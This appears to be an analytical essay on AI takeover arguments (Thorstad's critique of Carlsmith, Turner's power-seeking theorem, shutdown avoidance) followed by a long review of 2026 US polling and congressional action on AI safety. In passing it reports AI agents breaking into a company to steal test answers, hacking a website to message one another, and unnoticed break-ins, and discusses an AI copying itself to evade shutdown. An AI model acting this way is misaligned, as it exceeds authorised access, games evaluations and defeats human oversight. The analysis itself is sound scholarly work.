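The objections so far concern motives and side effects, but a few philosophers question whether there is good reason to expect AI to seize power at all. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The first three steps are that companies will be able to build powerful AI agents, that they will have strong incentives to do so, and that agents that share human aims will be much harder to build than agents that only seem to share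 them. The last three are that some of the flawed agents will seek power over people, that they will succeed to the point of disempowering humanity, and that this will be a catastrophe.

The steps about flawed agents and power depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals should all seek money and computers and try to stay switched on. Doing so will probably help an agent achieve whatever it ultimately wants.

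Thorstad separates three claims that this idea combines: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will therefore pursue power, and that it will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. He accepts the first but points out that the others do not follow from it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system would have to care remarkably little about anything else to sacrifice humanity for more power.

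Supporters reply that training can produce such a system. Developers reward what they can measure, which may differ from what they want. In one experiment, a program rewarded when it could see no dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad answers that such examples come from very simple programs. He asked GPT-4o, now an old model, what it would do as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

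He then turns to attempts to prove the point mathematically. The best known is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who modelled an agent that moves between situations and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a situation as

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable total reward − reward now)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards, and the average covers the goals it might have. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most goals, a situation that leaves more options open gives the agent at least as much power as one that leaves fewer. An agent that is switched off has only the option of staying off, so for most goals the best plan is to avoid being switched off.

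The mathematician uses "most" in an unusual sense, to mean most of the possible ways of shuffling a goal's rewards among the situations. Thorstad applies this method to himself. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these acts at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to shuffle the four values among the four acts, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. This does not mean he has a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random, and training does not assign an AI system's values at random either.

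He also proposes replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the agent's world, so by the same theorem most goals favour going there. If that is right, engineers have an easy way to make an agent harmless. If it is wrong, because the agent would realise that all the sheep are much alike, then counting options is a poor guide to behaviour.

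Thorstad is persuasive about the theorem. It does not show that real systems will disempower anyone, and campaigners should not present it as if it did. His evidence about real systems is much weaker because it relies on what models say they would do, which can differ from what they do. OpenAI's agents broke into a company and stole the answers to a test, though they could presumably have explained why that was wrong. But the break-in was a way to get test answers, not control of humanity, so it also fits his distinction between seeking some power and seeking all of it.

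He concludes that the policy interest in existential risk needs a correspondingly strong argument, and mentions SB 1047 as a bill aimed largely at hypothetical existential risks. But the bill also covered disasters far smaller than extinction. A reader could accept his whole argument and still support the bill, because a terrorist could use an AI-designed virus even if the AI had no goals of its own.

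Swoboda and colleagues also find two popular arguments from the opposite side unconvincing. One is that the real problem is human frailty, such as carelessness, greed and gullibility, so people should work on that and ignore stories about superintelligence. They reply that nobody can tell which kinds of carelessness matter most without studying how a disaster might unfold.

The other argument is that humanity will have many chances to intervene. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI system were trying to exterminate them, and would turn off the computers. (He has since said that AI could kill many people, mainly through misuse.) Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would already have copied itself elsewhere or made itself indispensable. They assume a lot, because they give the imagined system whatever ability it needs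 to win.

The events of 2026 are a better test of Schmidt's confidence, at least for today's systems. Hugging Face noticed the attack, and the damage was limited, but OpenAI and Anthropic took much longer than Schmidt expected to notice what their own models had done.

The most promising time to intervene is before a dangerous AI is built. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long scorned AI doom, wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is simple: "don't build one." He meant this to show that there was little to worry about. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that competing companies would hold back, since no laboratory joined the pause that campaigners requested in 2023. ControlAI wants governments to ban building such a system.

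## Does public concern move legislators?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and nearly ten times as many support safety standards for its developers as oppose them. As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models. Such a gap between opinion and law can last for years because politicians have little electoral reason to act on a belief that doesn't affect how people vote. What people believe, how much they care, and what legislators do about it are therefore separate questions.

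### What Americans said in September 2026

Quinnipiac University published a national poll of adults, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September, about three weeks after the warnings from Anthropic's staff. In the poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The 38% is more informative than the 73% total that made the headline, because a person who puts the danger at one in a thousand could honestly be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen.

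Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers worried people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Participants in the 2025 chatbot survey had rarely thought of malicious use on their own. Many people therefore seem to recognise this danger when a pollster names it, even if they don't think of it first.

In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none.

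In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% of adults held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The figures come from a survey of 2,140 adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago.

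The people counted in these percentages aren't necessarily thinking of extinction. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also brought up *Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Few people want to stop AI outright when they can choose to slow it down. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down, the most popular option, and 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, also says in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Most people CBS polled worried that AI models would act on their own to harm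 people, though they were also optimistic about scientific advances.

### Did the alarm change anyone's mind?

Quinnipiac's September poll repeated a question from March. In March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did, a difference small enough to be chance. A summer of break-ins and a month of warnings about extinction apparently did not increase this concern. It had grown earlier, as Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) puts the March figure 11 points above that of April 2025.

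But the question is about daily life. Someone who began to fear in September that AI would kill everyone within a decade had no particular reason to expect it to make their daily life worse soon, so they could have given the same answer both times. A repeated question about human survival would have been a much better test, but none of these pollsters reports one.

Other results suggest that the worry was already widespread. In 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 80% said yes, while 9% preferred speed. When Quinnipiac asked a similar question a year later, 9% were again opposed. Trippenbach and colleagues noted in 2025 that about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and that the figure was holding steady. Quinnipiac's 73% is higher, but the question was different.

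The table shows why polls by different organisations can't settle the matter. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the January figure, from a Fox News poll. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the May figure, from the Economist and YouGov. The third figure comes from Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026).

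| Poll | Date in 2026 | Who answered | Said AI is moving too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, reported by RealClearPolling | January | Registered voters | 59% |
| Economist/YouGov, reported by Tech Newsday | May | Americans | 71% |
| Poll reported by Gold | September | Voters | 50% |
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | 24–28 September | Adults | 64% |

The figures show less worry among Americans in the month when AI employees warned of human extinction than in May, probably because the pollsters asked different people different questions. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, for example, describes its question as one about the "use" of AI, whereas AP-NORC asked about its development.

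Polls differ on which generation is more worried. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. Fox found that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to think AI was moving too fast.

### The answer depends on the alternative

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much a pollster can change a result, without misleading anyone, by changing the alternatives offered. The institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and asked about several policies in more than one way. In one case, 63% chose a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

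Supporters and opponents of a halt could therefore both quote this survey accurately. Quinnipiac found 30% support for stopping, which falls between this survey's two figures, and its respondents could also choose slowing down. Support for banning local data centres varied less. It was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safety, security and job protections.

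The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found majority support each time, but the level ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question. That 19-point range is much wider than the two-point shift in answers to Quinnipiac's question between March and September. The question with the least support, about national-security testing of the most capable models, still had 59% in favour and 23% opposed.

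The largest figures come from statements that people could only agree or disagree with. Eighty-six per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, and the one about the off switch included neither a cost nor a way of building one. A senator can learn from the 86% figure that hardly anybody dislikes the idea, but can learn little about support for a particular bill.

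Some voters change their minds about limiting AI when they consider China, as opponents of regulation usually say they would, but many still prefer caution. In a 2024 poll by the conservative America's New Majority Project, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33% after people considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, but half still wanted limits. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that when Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries such as China, eight in ten chose careful development. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* likewise reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

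Nobody in any of the polls had to give up anything to choose safety, and a voter who accepts losing a lead in the abstract might feel differently after seeing an advertisement about Chinese drones.

Even a simple approval rating depends on the answer options. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of President Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. *Trump and AI* (2026), an unsigned one-page summary of a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 15 and 16 September, reports that 19% approved, 52% disapproved and 29% were not sure. Among those with an opinion, 27% (19 out of 71) approved, which is fairly close to AP-NORC's figure. Much of the apparent disagreement between the polls therefore comes from people who said they weren't sure.

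### How much does it matter to people?

Most of the autumn polls asked about AI on its own. The eight in ten people who told AP-NORC that human control should be a high priority were comparing it with other aims of AI policy, such as innovation, not with health care or rent. To find out whether AI affects votes, pollsters have to ask people to weigh it against other issues.

In June 2025, Seismic ran the survey that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, questioning about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents put AI well down their list of problems, behind unemployment, war, climate change and others.

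Among the same people, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as part of a broader grievance that life is becoming more pressured and less stable. If they are right, a politician can campaign against AI to great effect without taking any interest in frontier models.

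Internet searches support the same conclusion. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout the letters and summits of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

All of this predates the break-ins, and AI may well have risen in the ranking since. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue than it was in June 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But people can expect AI to matter more in politics, or oppose superintelligent AI, without choosing a candidate on that basis.

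Many people also seem to hold their opinions loosely. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans were not sure what they thought of the president's AI policy, even though he had spent that week calling the danger a hoax. Rutgers University found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%, according to its *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, while overall confidence had barely changed. The obvious explanation is that people follow their party, since the White House had changed hands in between. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation, so this preference has so far not split along party lines as confidence has.

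Neither party has persuaded voters that it would handle AI well. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. The Washington Times (2026) had described similar distrust of both parties in an NBC News poll in March. Politicians like to campaign on issues where voters already prefer their party, and neither party had that advantage on AI.

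### What usually happens to broad but shallow support

Public opinion influences legislation, but much less reliably when few people are paying attention. The political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion with law on 39 policies across the American states. In 2012 they reported that the law matched the majority's wishes only about half the time, and more often on issues that attracted more public attention. Pepper Culpepper, who studies business and politics, argues that companies do best on subjects the public ignores, because officials then rely on the companies' expertise and seldom hear from anyone else.

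Trippenbach and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in 2025, predicting that policy would favour the technology industry unless there was a large public campaign. They take hope from research crediting nearly 300 interest groups in the United States with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. These successes show that organised campaigns can matter even when most of the public doesn't take part, though they don't show how many groups failed.

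Gun control shows that a measure can fail despite broad public support. In early 2013, a few months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School, around nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. The Senate's bill to expand the checks got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Guns were the most important issue for many opponents but not for most supporters. In 2022, Congress passed a gun law about a month after another school shooting, but it was much narrower than universal checks.

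Solender cites the 2022 law as evidence that the parties now cooperate most often in response to crises. His other examples are the infrastructure and semiconductor laws that the same Congress passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. These are weaker evidence, since the need to repair bridges, for example, had little to do with the attack. The 2013 vote also shows that a crisis may not be enough.

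On this record, the September alarm will probably produce many statements and few votes. Any law that did pass would probably require less of companies than voters say they want. Companies that want no federal rules also have an advantage, because they get that result whenever Congress fails to agree.

### Congress in September

Congress was doing little work on AI when the alarm began. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported on 4 September that lawmakers were focused on other matters and that the Senate was in recess until the 14th. By then the Hugging Face break-in had been public for seven weeks. News had also just emerged that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another.

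Within days of the warnings from Anthropic's staff, members of both parties were promoting bills and founding new groups. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that the break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about what rogue agents could do. Solender reported that a Republican and a Democrat in the House were founding a caucus for small AI businesses that would also work on federal rules. Ted Lieu privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan committee on AI if the party won the House.

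This burst of activity can't have been a response to a large change in what voters believed, because the polls don't show one. Voters were already worried in the spring, but in September insiders spoke up, the press covered little else for several days, and politicians had to say something when reporters asked. Public concern may have made it safe for them to sound worried, but it hadn't had that effect earlier in the year.

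Public concern did not move the people who decide what Congress votes on. Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before leaving for a six-week recess that ran past the election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him on 15 September saying of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He thought that warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Quinnipiac found that three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which suggests that most voters would disagree with him about self-policing. He evidently didn't expect them to punish him for his position in the election seven weeks later.

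In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but he wasn't sure it would "get any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal close to a vote. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, but he still wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself first, and then Congress could write some of its rules into law.

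AI was still a low priority for politicians. Roll Call reported that Republican senators held their regular policy lunch on the day Johnson spoke, and several said afterwards that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

Democrats weren't united either. The Obernolte-Trahan bill was the most comprehensive bipartisan proposal, but as then written it would have overridden state laws. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) report that many Democrats ruled it out for this reason, and that Democratic leaders also resented Trahan for proposing it without them. By 9 October the Thune-Klobuchar bill appeared far from a deal. Hashim and Irwin predicted that nothing would pass in 2026, and nothing had by 5 December.

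### Did public concern achieve anything?

The clearest change is that, by December, none of the three main bills on frontier models would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Voters disliked overriding the states. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let them regulate it until Congress acts and 20% would let them indefinitely.

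The September alarm explains at most part of this. The Senate had already rejected a moratorium on state AI rules almost unanimously in 2025. Democrats also expected to win Congress, so they had less reason to accept a compromise they disliked.

The administration also acted, though it never admitted that there was anything to worry about. At its first meeting, in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on the risks AI poses to cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned an official to set up incident reporting. Commissioning the report suggests that Trump did not believe the whole subject was a hoax. Public opinion may have given him a motive. In *Trump and AI*, the poll from mid-September, 76% of likely voters prioritized safety in AI and 12% prioritized innovation, while 55% thought Trump prioritized innovation. But the break-ins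 and advice from the intelligence agencies could explain the task force just as well.

State officials acted on the concerns that voters rank higher. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. They didn't need a new law because they could sue under existing consumer protection statutes.

### The campaign money

The industry's supporters had planned to make legislators afraid of regulating AI. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

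Leading the Future was in trouble by mid-October 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's staff, and Conway's spokesman said that Conway regretted giving. The committee and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left. These sums add up to less than half of the original $100 million, so donors probably didn't give all the money they had promised.

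More than a quarter of the spending, $8.2 million, went toward opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for a Manhattan seat in Congress. He lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so Hashim and Irwin consider the result hardly a win for Leading the Future.

That is true of the seat, but the money could still have deterred other legislators. A state legislator considering sponsoring the next RAISE Act will remember what happened to Bores, and probably won't check what his opponent said about AI afterwards. Nobody can measure how many bills this fear prevents, because those bills are never written.

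Committees that favour regulation were raising money as Leading the Future faltered. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. A new committee, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported.

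Hashim and Irwin conclude that the safety coalition is willing to outspend its opponents. The sums they list don't establish this, because they total $8.2 million, exactly what Leading the Future spent against Bores alone. The safety committees certainly spent more than that over the whole campaign, but their advantage was in momentum. Some of their money also comes from the AI company Anthropic and its employees, so a voter who distrusts the industry might wonder which rules the company is paying for.

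Leading the Future's support for Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, is the best sign that the politics had changed. The committee was founded to discourage regulation, but it spent a small sum, $200,000, supporting Moran, who wants the government to be able to turn off its donors' models.

### Was the election about AI?

AI was more visible in the 2026 midterms than in any earlier election. Data centres featured prominently in major races. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and wanted to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. On 3 November, the Democrats won control of Congress.

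The midterm result is poor evidence that voters wanted AI regulation. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm election, and Trump was unpopular in general. In *Trump and AI*, 37% of respondents approved of his job performance and 61% disapproved. Voters were almost evenly divided on which party to trust with AI, so the issue can't have given the Democrats much of a lead by itself. It may have helped particular candidates, especially where people were angry about a local data centre, but that anger may have had nothing to do with the AI systems run there.

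Both parties are nevertheless preparing to campaign on AI in 2028. Transformer, the news site that Hashim edits, published its own poll in early December and reports that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. This matches the September polls, but here too, "slowdown" appeals to people who would disagree about a specific law. Moran wrote in the same series that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Trahan argued that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver theirs.

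### The next Congress

The new majority will control which bills reach a vote from January, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep AI bills off the floor. Maria Cantwell, who was in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee if her party won, has proposed "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts. Democrats want to prevent AI's worst harms, as the headline of Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests, but Nvidia is also competing for legislators' attention. Members of both parties spent the first week of December questioning Nvidia's Jensen Huang about chips that may have reached China, and many more hearings on the subject are likely.

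Most bills in the Senate need 60 votes. By Amram's rough count, 42 senators had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously by November. Even if all 42 had supported a single bill, it would have been 18 votes short, and many would probably disagree about what it should say. Trump could also veto whatever passed, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House.

A deal would probably involve state laws, which many Republicans want a federal law to replace. The policy analyst Adam Thierer said in October that there would be no compromise until Cantwell took this demand seriously. Democrats have just spent several months removing such provisions from their bills, and voters agree with them. Celeste Maloy is the only Republican on any of the three main bills.

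The election forecaster Nate Silver predicted in November, with "medium confidence", that a single major AI disruption to a system such as banking or aviation would very quickly change what politicians are willing to consider. The history of gun laws suggests that he may be right about the speed, and that Congress would then pass whatever was already drafted and least controversial. December's detailed bills could therefore matter even if none passes in its current form.

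California may act first. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say the states offer the best chance of fast, decisive action. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations from Newsom's report, including the power to cap recursive self-improvement. Democrats hold large majorities in both houses of the legislature, and a state law does not need 60 votes in the US Senate or Trump's signature, although his administration could challenge it in court.
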